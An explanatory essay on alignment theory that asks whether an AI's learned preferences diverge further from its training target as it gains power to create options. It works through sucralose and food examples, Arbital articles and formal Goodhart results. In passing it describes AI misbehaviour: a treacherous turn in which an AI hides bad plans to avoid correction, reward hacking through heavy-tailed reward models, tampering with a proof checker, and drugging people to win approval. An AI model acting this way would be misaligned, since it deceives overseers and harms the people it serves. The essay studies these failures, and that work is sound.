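# Does the gap between an AI's preferences and its training target grow as the AI gains power to create new options?

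## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

People evolved a taste for sweetness when sweet things were mostly fruit and honey, so anyone who sought them out also got energy. Chemists have since learned to make artificial sweeteners such as sucralose, which tastes like sugar but supplies almost no energy, and people still enjoy it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that something similar will happen with powerful AI. Their argument is part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. They argue that training gives an AI preferences that produce good behaviour among the options it meets in training. A much more capable AI could invent options that satisfy those preferences better but give its trainers far less of what they wanted, so the gap between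 what the trainers wanted and what they get would widen as the AI gained power. The argument appears in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, and sucralose is one of their examples.

### How training selects preferences

Today's AI models are very large collections of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a reply. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes how developers set these weights. They start out random. Each time the model produces an output, an automatic procedure adjusts every weight slightly, according to whether that weight made the correct answer in the training data more or less likely. After billions of repetitions, the outputs become reliably good. Later rounds of training often replace the correct answer with a score,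 such as a human rater's judgment of which of two replies is better.

This procedure works on the model's outputs and doesn't inspect its preferences. A preference therefore survives or disappears only through the behaviour it produces on the kinds of choices that training presents. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, a page of the supplement, with an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might prefer smooth, regular arm movements, approving looks from the owner, or bright colours, and most likely it has some mixture of preferences. Any of these gets the barn painted. But an AI that prefers bright colours has no particular use for barns once it can make brighter things. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues more generally that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different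 outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels to explain why they expect training to produce a wrong preference when many preferences fit. A squirrel that understood winter, starvation and reproduction could store nuts as part of a plan to have offspring, but that takes a sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive the winter long before any such brain existed. Mutation could much more easily produce a bare urge to hide nuts. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, likewise tends to pick up whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. The training data may not distinguish the intended preference from similar ones. If users reward an AI for replies they like, the rewards fit "help the user" and "get the user to say that you helped" about equally well, and the second may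 be easier to learn. This is a reason to expect some mismatch, but it gives little indication of how large the mismatch will be.

### Three meanings of "the gap grows"

The *training target* (V) is what the trainers selected for or, in the biological comparison, what natural selection selected for. A *drive* is a learned preference that steers an agent's choices, and U stands for all of the agent's drives combined. The *option set* (S) contains every outcome the agent can bring about at a given level of knowledge, technology and resources. A *substitute* is an option that satisfies a drive without delivering the training target, as sucralose satisfies a taste for sweetness without supplying energy.

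Take an agent that picks the option in S with the highest U, and call its choice x. There are three things people might mean when they say that its gap grows as S expands:

- The level falls. The level is V(x), the amount of the training target that the chosen option delivers.
- The shortfall rises. The shortfall is the most of the target that any available option would deliver, minus what the chosen option delivers:

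$$\text{shortfall}(S) = \max_{y \in S} V(y) - V(x)$$

- Disagreement spreads. The agent and its trainers would choose differently in a larger share of the choices that the agent faces.

The level and the shortfall can rise together. Someone who lives near a good supermarket may eat better than any of their distant ancestors and still eat much worse than they could with the food on sale there. The level and the shortfall cannot both fall as long as the agent keeps its old options, because new options can only improve the best available outcome or leave it unchanged. Any fall in the level therefore raises the shortfall by at least as much. Disagreement is a looser measure than either, because it counts choices and ignores how much each one matters. An agent could differ from its trainers on nearly everything with trivial losses, or on one decision with an enormous loss.

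The shortfall is the main measure of the gap here because it compares what an agent delivers with the best it could have delivered with the same power. But the shortfall can grow even when the AI does well. If an AI always achieved nine tenths of the best possible result, its shortfall would grow as that best result improved, though its trainers would have little reason to object. A rising shortfall is therefore worrying mainly when the level of what the AI delivers stagnates or falls.

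In all three senses, the claim would hold even if the AI's preferences never changed, because it is about the outcomes that a fixed U selects from a growing S.

### From candy bars to superintelligence

Yudkowsky described the human half of the pattern in a March 2007 essay on superstimuli, which are artificial objects that trigger an instinct more strongly than anything in nature does. The essay was about candy bars and video games, but it already used the vocabulary of machine learning. A candy bar has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any ancestral food, so it lies far outside the data on which evolution "trained" human taste. Yudkowsky attributed such products to market competition. A company can take a rival's customers by making its product slightly more tempting, but because nobody can taste healthfulness, it has no equally strong incentive to make the product as healthy as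 it is tasty.

Other animals also respond to superstimuli but do not make them. Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010), an article featuring the psychologist Deirdre Barrett, noted that animals encounter them only in laboratories, and that an animal that escapes returns to natural stimuli and responses. People live in surroundings they made themselves, so they have no natural environment to return to. This is the important difference for the AI argument because it links the problem to an agent's ability to create options.

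*Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in alignment and mathematics, applied this idea to AI. A context disaster occurs when an AI does good while it is weak and harm once it is stronger. The article lists several ways this can happen, and the relevant one is headed "More possibilities, more problems". Its example is an AI that tries to produce as many smiles as possible. While the AI is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its work well. With more intelligence and better technology, it can give people heroin, stretch their mouths with steel fingers, or fill the reachable galaxies with microscopic smiley faces. The AI's criterion stays the same, but the option that best satisfies it is now a terrible one.

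Arbital also has a semi-formal version. Let π₁ be the policy, or plan of action, that the AI expects to do best by U among the narrow range of policies it can handle early on, and let π₂ be the corresponding choice from a wider range later. Set the zero point of V at the value of not running the AI at all. "More possibilities, more problems" then describes the case in which

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1] > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_2] < 0$$

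where 𝔼 means the expected value. In the first inequality the AI and its programmers both expect a good result, which separates this case from what the article calls a treacherous turn. There the AI already knows that its plans will end badly by human standards and behaves well in the meantime so that nobody corrects it. The growing gap needs no such deception; an AI could be entirely open about its drives, and neither it nor anyone else might yet have thought of the option that later proves so attractive.

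The two inequalities describe a fall in the level from better than nothing to worse than nothing, which is a stronger claim than a rising shortfall. They define this situation but don't explain why it would occur. The article gives reasons to expect it. A learning algorithm can fit an AI's drives to the early options alone, and patches can block one expression of a bad tendency but leave the tendency in place. The article also describes a statistical effect called Goodhart's Curse. If U is an imperfect stand-in for V, choosing the option with the highest U favours options where U overrates V, and this effect grows with the number of options.

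Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *You Don't Get What You Train For*, presents the claim to general readers. In AI Frontiers' account of the chapter, an AI trained to win people's approval might, with more control over its surroundings than it had in training, find that drugging people is the best way to get them to express happiness. Or it might have some stranger preference, best satisfied by something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. The most exact wording is perhaps on the supplement page *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, which describes the worry as being about drives that line up with helpfulness under typical conditions but "would prefer other conditions and outcomes even more". Soares stressed the growth of the gap in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*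 (2025), saying that slight deviations in training can become very big ones later. In the human case, Soares said, the deviation was hard to see until people were smart enough to "make more options for themselves"; an observer of early humans would have seen little sign of it beyond an unusual enthusiasm for honeycomb.

Readers have sometimes taken different claims from the book. In Overcoming Bias' *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases it as claiming that knowing how a mind was trained does little to help you predict what it will want outside training. That is compatible with an AI whose later wants turn out, by luck, to be harmless, whereas the claim about a growing gap is that the AI's preferences will move further from its training target as it gains power.

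In the supplement passage *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the natural objection that current AIs mostly misbehave in odd corner cases. They argue that for a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, "practically every choice becomes extreme". Today's systems only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligence would meet them constantly because it could think of and build so many things that its training never contained. They again make the comparison with food, since nearly everything in a modern shop is extreme by our ancestors' standards.

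They add a technical reason, that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at the extremes. They support it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values, and that the result may be very bad if people care about one of those others. A theorem covers the simplest case. If a linear function has a maximum over a region with flat sides and corners, it reaches that maximum at at least one corner.

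The passage makes a good case that a very capable AI would rarely be in familiar situations, and that its disagreement with its trainers could therefore spread from a few choices to most of them. It doesn't establish how large the loss would be. Many foods that our ancestors never saw are nourishing, and the theorem shows where U is highest but not how high or low V is at that corner.

### The argument in four premises

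Put together, the argument for a growing shortfall looks like this:

1. Training fits an AI's drives to a small part of the options it could ever have.
2. The drives that fit those options differ from the training target.
3. More power adds options that satisfy the drives better than anything in training did, while delivering less of the target than other available options would.
4. The AI takes those options.

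This conclusion is narrower than the book's. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the larger argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* That argument also depends on two premises, that superintelligent AIs will be in a position to take over the world and that the world they most want would be worthless to people. A shortfall could grow for a long time even if both were false.

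The first premise is nearly certain for any fixed course of training. Critics who dispute it argue that training need not stay fixed, because developers could widen training and testing as the AI's options grow.

The second premise is hard to settle because good behaviour in training is weak evidence for or against it. As Soares pointed out in the Clearer Thinking interview, an AI that cares about the right things and an AI that cares about something that merely overlaps with them would both do well in training. This also leaves open the possibility that training sometimes produces the intended goals. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* treats proxies, meaning goals that went along with reward in training, as one hypothesis among several about what a trained AI ends up pursuing. The main objection to this premise is that today's models learn human concepts such as honesty very early, from human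 text, whereas natural selection had no way to give our ancestors the concept of genetic fitness.

The support for the third premise comes mostly from thought experiments. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have given humans a deep satisfaction in killing anteaters that threaten a colony. The humans then breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies so they can kill more of them, and some of the anteaters eat many ants first. The ants could not have ruled this out beforehand, because they have no concept of a farm. The story shows convincingly that trainers may be unable to list the dangerous options in advance, but it cannot show that an AI would usually prefer those options to ones that satisfy both its drive and the training target, as fresh fruit in winter satisfies both the taste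 for sweetness and the need for energy. Critics who think an AI with partly right drives would use extra power to achieve more of the target are disputing this premise.

The fourth is about how an agent chooses. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay already allowed that people can foresee the harm in a temptation and turn it down, though this takes some effort. Two objections start from similar possibilities. One, which Carlsmith develops, is that an AI could reject certain kinds of action instead of looking for the outcome that scores highest by its drives. The other comes from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, whose *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares some unintended preferences to hunger, which strongly shapes people's behaviour when food is short and is fairly cheap to satisfy today. If developers gave an AI what such a preference calls for, the AI would have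 much less reason to look for a better way to satisfy it.

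## Why would adding options pull an AI's choice away from its training target?

Suppose an agent gains new options and keeps all its old ones, so that its old option set S becomes part of a larger set S′. Call its old choice x and its new choice x′, each the option with the highest U in its set. Since x is still available, the agent will only leave it for something that its drives rank at least as high:

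$$U(x') \ge U(x)$$

The AI's new choice may deliver more of the training target V, less of it or the same amount, because V played no part in the choice.

Ties aside, an agent that changes its choice always moves to a new option, since it already had all the old ones and preferred x. What happens to the level therefore depends entirely on the new options that the agent's drives rank above x. The other new options don't affect what the agent does, but one of them can still raise the shortfall if it would have delivered a lot of V. The change in the shortfall has two parts:

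$$\text{shortfall}(S') - \text{shortfall}(S) = \Big[\max_{y \in S'} V(y) - \max_{y \in S} V(y)\Big] - \Big[V(x') - V(x)\Big]$$

The first bracket is the improvement in the best available option, which is never negative. The second is the change in the level, which can be positive or negative. The shortfall grows whenever the best available option improves by more than the level does. This can happen when the agent passes over a good new option or takes a bad one.

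### A worked example with food

Suppose each food has a sweetness, U, and an energy, V, and an agent always eats the sweetest food it can get. At first it can get a leaf (1, 1), a root (2, 3), berries (4, 5) and honey (8, 9), where each pair gives illustrative values for U and V.

| Foods available | Choice | Level | Best available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, root, berries, honey | Honey | 9 | 9 | 0 |
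| Add ice cream (10, 11) and fat pudding (3, 14) | Ice cream | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| Add a sucralose drink (14, 0) | Sucralose drink | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Add honeyed fat (16, 16) | Honeyed fat | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Among the original foods, honey is the sweetest and also has the most energy, so there is no shortfall. Adding only the pudding would have created a shortfall of 5, because the agent would have kept eating honey even though the pudding has more energy. Ice cream is sweeter than honey and has more energy, so adding it raises the energy the agent gets to 11 and cuts the shortfall to 3.

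The sucralose drink does the kind of damage that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. The level drops from 11 to 0, although every earlier food is still available. Adding honeyed fat then completely reverses the damage, even though the drink is still available and the agent's taste hasn't changed. A later invention at (20, 0) would reopen the gap, this time to 16.

So the gap grows with an AI's power to create options only if the new options that its drives rank highest tend to deliver much less of the target than the best alternatives would.

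### Wider reach can help or harm

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study a different question, when a person should let an imperfectly aligned agent decide on their behalf, and come to a similar view. They call the range of decision problems open to an agent its "reach". In one example, Alice and Bob open boxes containing gains or losses, and each opens a box only if its expected payoff isn't negative. Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to those and two more, which pay 2.5 and 5 on average and never lose money. On a score where lower is better, Alice gets −0.11 and Bob gets −1.57. Alice would still gain by letting Bob choose if he kept a fee smaller than his advantage.

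Even an agent that tried to minimise Alice's payoff would be worth using if the worst of its options were better for her than the best of her own. But as Herrmann and colleagues note, reach can also make things much worse if it brings much worse options. All these comparisons are about the level, because they compare what Alice gets through Bob with what she would get alone, so they don't rule out a growing shortfall.

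The same paper contains a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a person should be willing to hand an agent every possible decision only if she would agree with its ranking of the options once she knew its beliefs and preferences. If the agent prefers *a* to *b* and she prefers *b* to *a*, the agent will choose wrongly when those are the only two options. This doesn't imply that a sufficiently powerful AI must go wrong unless its alignment is nearly perfect, because the theorem covers every possible menu, including menus without any of the good options, whereas a growing option set keeps them. For example, the agent with the sweet tooth chooses badly between honey and sucralose but perfectly from the full list, which includes honeyed fat.

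### Many drives fit the same training

One reason to accept the further premise is that training settles so little about an agent's drives. The four original foods make eleven menus of two or more items. An agent that wants sweetness, an agent that wants energy and an agent that weighs the two equally all choose the same food from each menu, so no amount of further training on those menus would distinguish them. Their choices differ once ice cream, fat pudding and the sucralose drink are added. The sweetness-seeker takes the drink, with a shortfall of 14, the energy-seeker takes the pudding, with a shortfall of 0, and the agent that weighs both takes the ice cream, with a shortfall of 3.

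Training is ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both in every training situation. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call this goal-environment ambiguity in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose training is ambiguous between the target and another goal that leads to very poor results outside training, and the training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that the method may then produce an agent that competently pursues the other goal in new situations.

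In one example, developers train an AI to say whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Every label in the training data is right, so the AI would earn the same score by giving the correct label as by giving the label the engineer would give. The two labels differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

This result shows that the bad case is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. It also assumes a training method that doesn't favor any agent over others that perform equally well, whereas real methods do.

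Even an AI with the right goal could surprise its trainers in new circumstances, because they don't know exactly what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned precisely how well two treatments work for its patients, then meets patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two different internal models fit everything observed in training. One predicts that the first treatment will succeed in 80% of the new patients and the second in 20%, while the other predicts 40% and 80%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

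Bellot and colleagues also prove that an AI's behaviour in training can sometimes rule out certain later choices. The rarer the later circumstances were in training, the fewer choices it rules out, until it rules out none. Behaviour in training is therefore a poor guide to what an AI would choose in circumstances that only a much more capable AI could create.

All this makes a growing gap possible, but not necessarily likely. Of the three agents above, one had no shortfall and another had a small one.

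### Being given options and inventing them

If new foods arrived at random, honeyed fat might turn up as readily as sucralose. But a cook who cares only about sweetness has no reason to work on fat pudding. A capable AI would likewise create many of its own options, and its drives would guide the search.

This kind of search can lead away from the target simply because it takes no account of it. As long as all sweetness comes from sugar, a cook looking for sweeter food will also find food with more energy. Once someone discovers sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy, the cook can find sweeter food that has less energy. Inventing new options puts the target at risk in the same way, because it can separate things that always came together in training.

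Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes how designers can fail to foresee this. They see that, among the options they can think of, the one with the highest U is also good by V, and conclude that the AI will choose it. But the AI searches a larger set, which includes an option they never considered, with a higher U and a much lower V. Arbital's example comes from a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI should try to maximise its gains in compressing sensory data, that is, in finding shorter descriptions of what it observes. Schmidhuber expected this to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would instead build devices that encrypt monotonous streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the key arrived and then compress almost to nothing, so each device would produce an enormous gain. Schmidhuber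 was discussing a goal that someone writes down, but Arbital notes that a criterion learned in training can fail in the same way when an AI's options expand.

A fix can leave the agent's underlying tendency in place. In the food example, if someone takes away the sucralose drink, an agent that has also invented a saccharin drink at (13, 0) switches to that.

Designers overlook such options, according to Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative*, because people mostly think of options they would be willing to use themselves. Someone trying to open a stuck jar doesn't consider dynamite. People may also stop thinking once they see that some good action would raise U, without asking whether another action would raise it more. People can find options they dislike, as chess players do when they look for their opponents' best moves. But Arbital suggests that this takes a deliberate effort to adopt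 the opponent's point of view, and that the effort is harder with goals no human ever had, such as covering everything in tiny smiley faces.

Designers therefore have good reason to distrust their own predictions of what an AI would choose. But the well-known counterexamples aren't a fair sample either, because critics such as Yudkowsky find them by looking for options with a high U and a low V. These examples show that such options exist, but they are little evidence of how often the option with the highest U has a low V.

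### When the substitute is cheaper

Sucralose will pull the agent away from energy permanently only if the agent prefers it to honeyed fat as well as to honey. An option that satisfies the agent's drive and also delivers the target has no built-in disadvantage, so the agent needs some reason to prefer a substitute. The most concrete reason is effort. If delivering the target takes effort and the agent's drives don't register the target, the agent can skip it and spend that effort on more of what it wants.

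In Arbital's longer version of the smiles example, the AI ends up building molecular computers that run the simplest and least resource-intensive version of whatever it counts as happiness. These computers are so simple that they have no experiences. A happy human might count too, but the same material would make a vast number of the computers.

A small model, again with illustrative numbers, shows why an agent might switch to a substitute only after it becomes powerful. Say that one unit of sweetness costs two units of effort when it comes from honey, and that it brings one unit of energy with it. Sucralose provides a unit of sweetness for one unit of effort and brings no energy, but the agent must first spend eight units on research. With a total budget of B, where B is at least 8, the agent can get

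$$\text{sweetness from honey} = \frac{B}{2}, \qquad \text{sweetness from sucralose} = B - 8$$

The two are equal when B is 16, and the full claimed pattern appears as the budget passes that point. Below it, the agent sticks with honey, and the energy it gets rises steadily with its power, so an observer would see only improvement. Above it, the agent switches to sucralose. Its energy falls from 8 to 0, and the shortfall, now B/2, keeps growing with the budget.

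The result depends heavily on how much effort each option takes. If better beekeeping cut the effort of getting honey to one unit, the agent would never do the research and the shortfall would stay at zero. Technology can make both the real thing and the substitute easier to get, and the argument holds only if the substitute ends up easier. The agent must also be insensitive to what the substitute lacks. People who drink diet soda still get hungry, and hunger makes them look for food with energy in it. An agent with several drives is harder to satisfy with a substitute for just one of the things it was trained on.

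### Does training favour the right drive because it is simple?

Counting the drives that fit the training data is a poor way to predict which of them training will produce. A large neural network can represent an enormous number of functions that match the same data and behave wildly everywhere else, yet trained networks usually handle new examples sensibly. A common explanation is that gradient descent favours simple functions. Many different weight settings compute the same simple function, and small errors in the weights change it little, so gradient descent finds it easily.

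Critics of the counting argument conclude that an AI's drives will depend on its training data in fairly regular ways. If the target is the simplest thing that fits the data, the AI may well learn it. In the code example, "say whether the code is correct" is arguably simpler than "say what this engineer would think", which requires a model of the engineer's blind spots.

An experiment with small AI agents supports the critics on regularity. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then trained most of the agents again with another goal object. Each training maze held only one object, so training didn't determine how an agent should choose between two.

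Brown and Young then tested the agents on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had encountered in training. Each agent's choices fitted a single ranking fairly well. Scores estimated from some of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. A model with only a few variables could also predict the rankings from the agents' training history.

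But the same agents show that a simple drive can still be the wrong one. They generalised more by shape than by colour, so an agent that had learned to find red crosses would tend to care more about crosses than about redness, although every object it had been rewarded for was both. Earlier research had found that image-processing networks of this kind favour shape, so the bias came from the learner, not from what the trainers wanted. Preferences from the first round of training also often survived the second, and agents trained on the same two goals in the opposite order could end up with quite different preferences.

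Natural selection had a similar bias, as the squirrel's bare urge to hide nuts illustrates: the simplest mechanism that worked was a proxy.

Imperfect feedback can also favour the wrong drive. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally in training will reproduce the evaluator's judgements, including the errors. An AI that always answered correctly would score worse, however simple its goal was.

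Arbital's broader reason for doubting that simplicity will help is that human values are complicated. The best outcome by a simple criterion will rarely be close to the best outcome by human values, just as you shouldn't expect a 1,000-byte program to roughly reproduce the text of *Hamlet*. This objection is strong against short written goals such as "maximise smiles", but weaker against a trained network, which has billions of weights and can learn a complicated drive from complicated data. Arbital warns, though, that a complicated criterion may also have an unforeseen maximum.

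The objection is weakest when the target is narrow. If developers train an AI to write mathematical proofs that a computer program checks, the simplest drive that fits its training may be to get the checker to accept the proof. That is almost exactly what the developers wanted, at least until the AI can tamper with the checker.

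## What does the mathematics of imperfect proxies predict as search widens?

An AI's drives can act as a proxy for its training target. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers try to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code. Program length may once have been a rough sign of work done, but the payments gave programmers a reason to write long programs even when shorter ones would do.

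Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen. Two of them involve interfering with the causes of the proxy or facing opponents who game it. The other two can arise simply because an agent chooses from more options:

- Regressional Goodhart: the proxy equals the target plus some error, so an agent that selects for a high proxy also selects for a large error.
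- Extremal Goodhart: options with an extreme proxy value differ from the ordinary ones in which people observed the proxy and the target going together, and the old relationship fails there.

Regressional Goodhart happens with every imperfect proxy. The chosen option will be worse than its proxy value suggests, but it may still be the best bet available. Extremal Goodhart can make it a bad bet. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The proxy may be a simplification that fits well in the observed range and badly beyond it, as a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve. Or the underlying process may change, as when wind stronger than an instrument was designed for makes it read too low.

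### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky's term "Goodhart's Curse" combines Goodhart's law with the winner's curse, an effect known from auctions. Suppose an item is worth $10 to everyone, and each bidder's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The winner is probably someone who overestimated. Similarly, anyone who estimates the value of many actions and takes the one with the highest estimate has probably overestimated that action, and the expected error grows with the number of actions.

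Selection also favours the actions whose estimates are least reliable. In Arbital's example, five actions are each worth $10, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest of the ten estimates belongs to one of the losing actions about 90% of the time.

The same selection applies to an AI that looks for options with a high U, so Yudkowsky expects it to favour options that its drives overrate. A more powerful AI can also find smaller flaws.

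A person who knows that their estimates are noisy can discount the ones that look too good. An AI with drives U has no reason to do this, since it wants U for its own sake and isn't using it to estimate anything. Developers could try to build an AI that treats U as its current estimate of some formally defined target T. The AI's estimate of T would then improve as it learned more, but any mistake in the definition of T would remain. Arbital gives the example of defining T as what human brains want most. The AI would listen to people's objections while it was unsure what that is, but once it had scanned a brain and concluded that the answer is heroin, it would learn nothing new from their objections.

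According to the article, nobody has convincingly worked out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse, and Scott Garrabrant has pointed out a simple case in which choosing the highest proxy value is still the best strategy.

### When wider search still helps

Suppose U and V each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. If an option has a known value of U, its expected V is then 0.8 times that value. An agent that draws n random options and takes the one with the highest U can therefore expect

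$$\mathbb{E}[V(x)] = 0.8 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{highest of } n \text{ standard normal draws}]$$

The highest V among the n options is also the maximum of n standard normal draws, so the expected shortfall is 0.2 times the expected value of that maximum.

| Options searched | Expected U of the choice | Expected level | Expected best V available | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
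| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 2.51 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.08 | 3.85 | 0.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.89 | 4.86 | 0.97 |

As the agent searches more options, it achieves more of the target but also falls further short of the best possible result. This kind of growing shortfall is fairly harmless, because the agent still gets four fifths of the best possible result however many options it searches. A weaker correlation between the proxy and the target would give a smaller fraction, but as long as the correlation is positive, the agent achieves more of the target by searching more widely.

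Even so, U becomes a poor guide to which of the top options is best. Among options with U above 4, the correlation between U and V is only about 0.28, because U hardly varies within that group and the remaining differences in V swamp it. The average V in the group is still about 3.4. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this "benign" Goodhart. Write X for the error U − V, and let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance. If V and X are jointly normal and a is greater than b, then for a high threshold m

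$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m$$

In the example, a is 1, b is 0.4 and c is −0.2, which again gives the factor of 0.8. As the threshold rises, the correlation among the selected options goes to zero while the expected target grows without limit. So evidence that a proxy has stopped tracking the target among the best options is not evidence that selecting for the proxy does harm.

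Large errors can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and true reward anywhere in a class of policies, the gap an optimiser encounters, and the largest drop in true reward during optimisation. An option with a U of 0 and a V of −4 has a large error, but an agent that has an option with a higher U will never take it.

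### Heavy-tailed errors

The normal distribution has light tails, so extreme values are very rare. They are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions, such as those of gains and losses in financial markets. If a proxy's errors have heavy tails and the target doesn't, an extremely high U is probably the result of a very large error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when this matters. They write the proxy U as the true value V plus an error X, and study the fraction α of options that score highest on U as α shrinks towards zero. They call the Goodhart effect weak if the correlation between U and V within that group goes to about zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if the correlation becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful.

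Their clearest example of a strong effect has a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error, independent of the target, that follows a power law: its probability density falls off as x to the power −β. They assume that β is greater than 3, so that the variance is finite, and leave out β = 4 for technical reasons. If ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the target, the correlation in the top group approaches

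$$\rho_\alpha \approx -\frac{\alpha^{1/(\beta-1)}}{\sqrt{12}\,(\beta-2)\,\varepsilon}$$

The minus sign comes from how far power-law errors overshoot. An option with a low V needs a larger error to pass any given threshold for U, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. The options with the highest U therefore tend to have a low V. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plotted example, the expected target first climbs towards 1, then drops sharply and ends at 0.5, the value a random choice would give.

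Small changes in the assumptions change the result. If the error follows an exponential distribution, it is expected to exceed the amount an option needed by the same margin, whatever that amount was, so the target rises to a plateau. If target and error both follow power laws and the target has the heavier tail, the correlation in the top group goes to 1, because an option with an extreme U most likely has an extreme V.

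The correlation in ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to how hard an agent can safely optimise. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive even with a correlation of 0.9, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normally distributed errors, a correlation of 0.8 was enough to pick one option in a million.

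El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually shift what its user wants. The proxy estimated the user's satisfaction but underestimated this habit-forming effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, the same as in the table above. The version with the best proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. With normal distributions it would have achieved about 80% of the best true score, but here it achieved less than 2%. They don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a correlation of 0.8 isn't enough to predict how well the version with the best proxy score will do.

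Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply similar reasoning to language models. Developers often train a model to score well on a reward model, a second network that predicts human ratings, and penalise it for straying too far from its original behaviour. The penalty is usually based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has heavy tails, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small penalty. This policy behaves almost exactly like the original model but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. It does hardly any better on the intended target, so the penalty does not ensure that a higher reward means better behaviour.

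They also prove two results about selecting options with U above a threshold when V and X are independent. If X has sufficiently heavy tails, V has a finite mean, and V's tail is sufficiently lighter than X's, the expected target falls back to its average as the threshold rises. If X has sufficiently light tails and V has no upper limit, the expected target grows without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice using two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random sequences of text fragments with each model, and another 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot with one of them. Two of the three sets of scores looked light-tailed, and the third was ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to change that conclusion. However, both models are small by today's standards, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't guarantee light-tailed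 errors.

### How far can the level fall?

If errors are independent of the target, choosing by U can't do worse, on average, than choosing at random. For any given size of error, an option with more V also has a higher U, so the agent is at least as likely to choose it. Heavy-tailed errors can still waste all of an agent's extra power. This happens in Kwa and colleagues' "catastrophic" Goodhart, where the model ends up about as useful as it was before training.

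A worse outcome requires errors that depend on the target, V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of V, but have heavier tails where V is lower. As selection becomes stricter, expected V falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder example, in which V can't go below zero and options with a small V tend to have large errors. Expected V then goes to zero, and does so faster when the errors have lighter tails. How the errors depend on V can therefore matter more than how heavy their tails are.

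Light tails don't guarantee a good result either. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V has a standard normal distribution, and U equals V except when V is between −1 and 1, where U has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every value of V. But almost all the options with a very high U come from that range, so the V of the option the agent picks can't rise much above 1 however many options it searches, while the best available V keeps growing.

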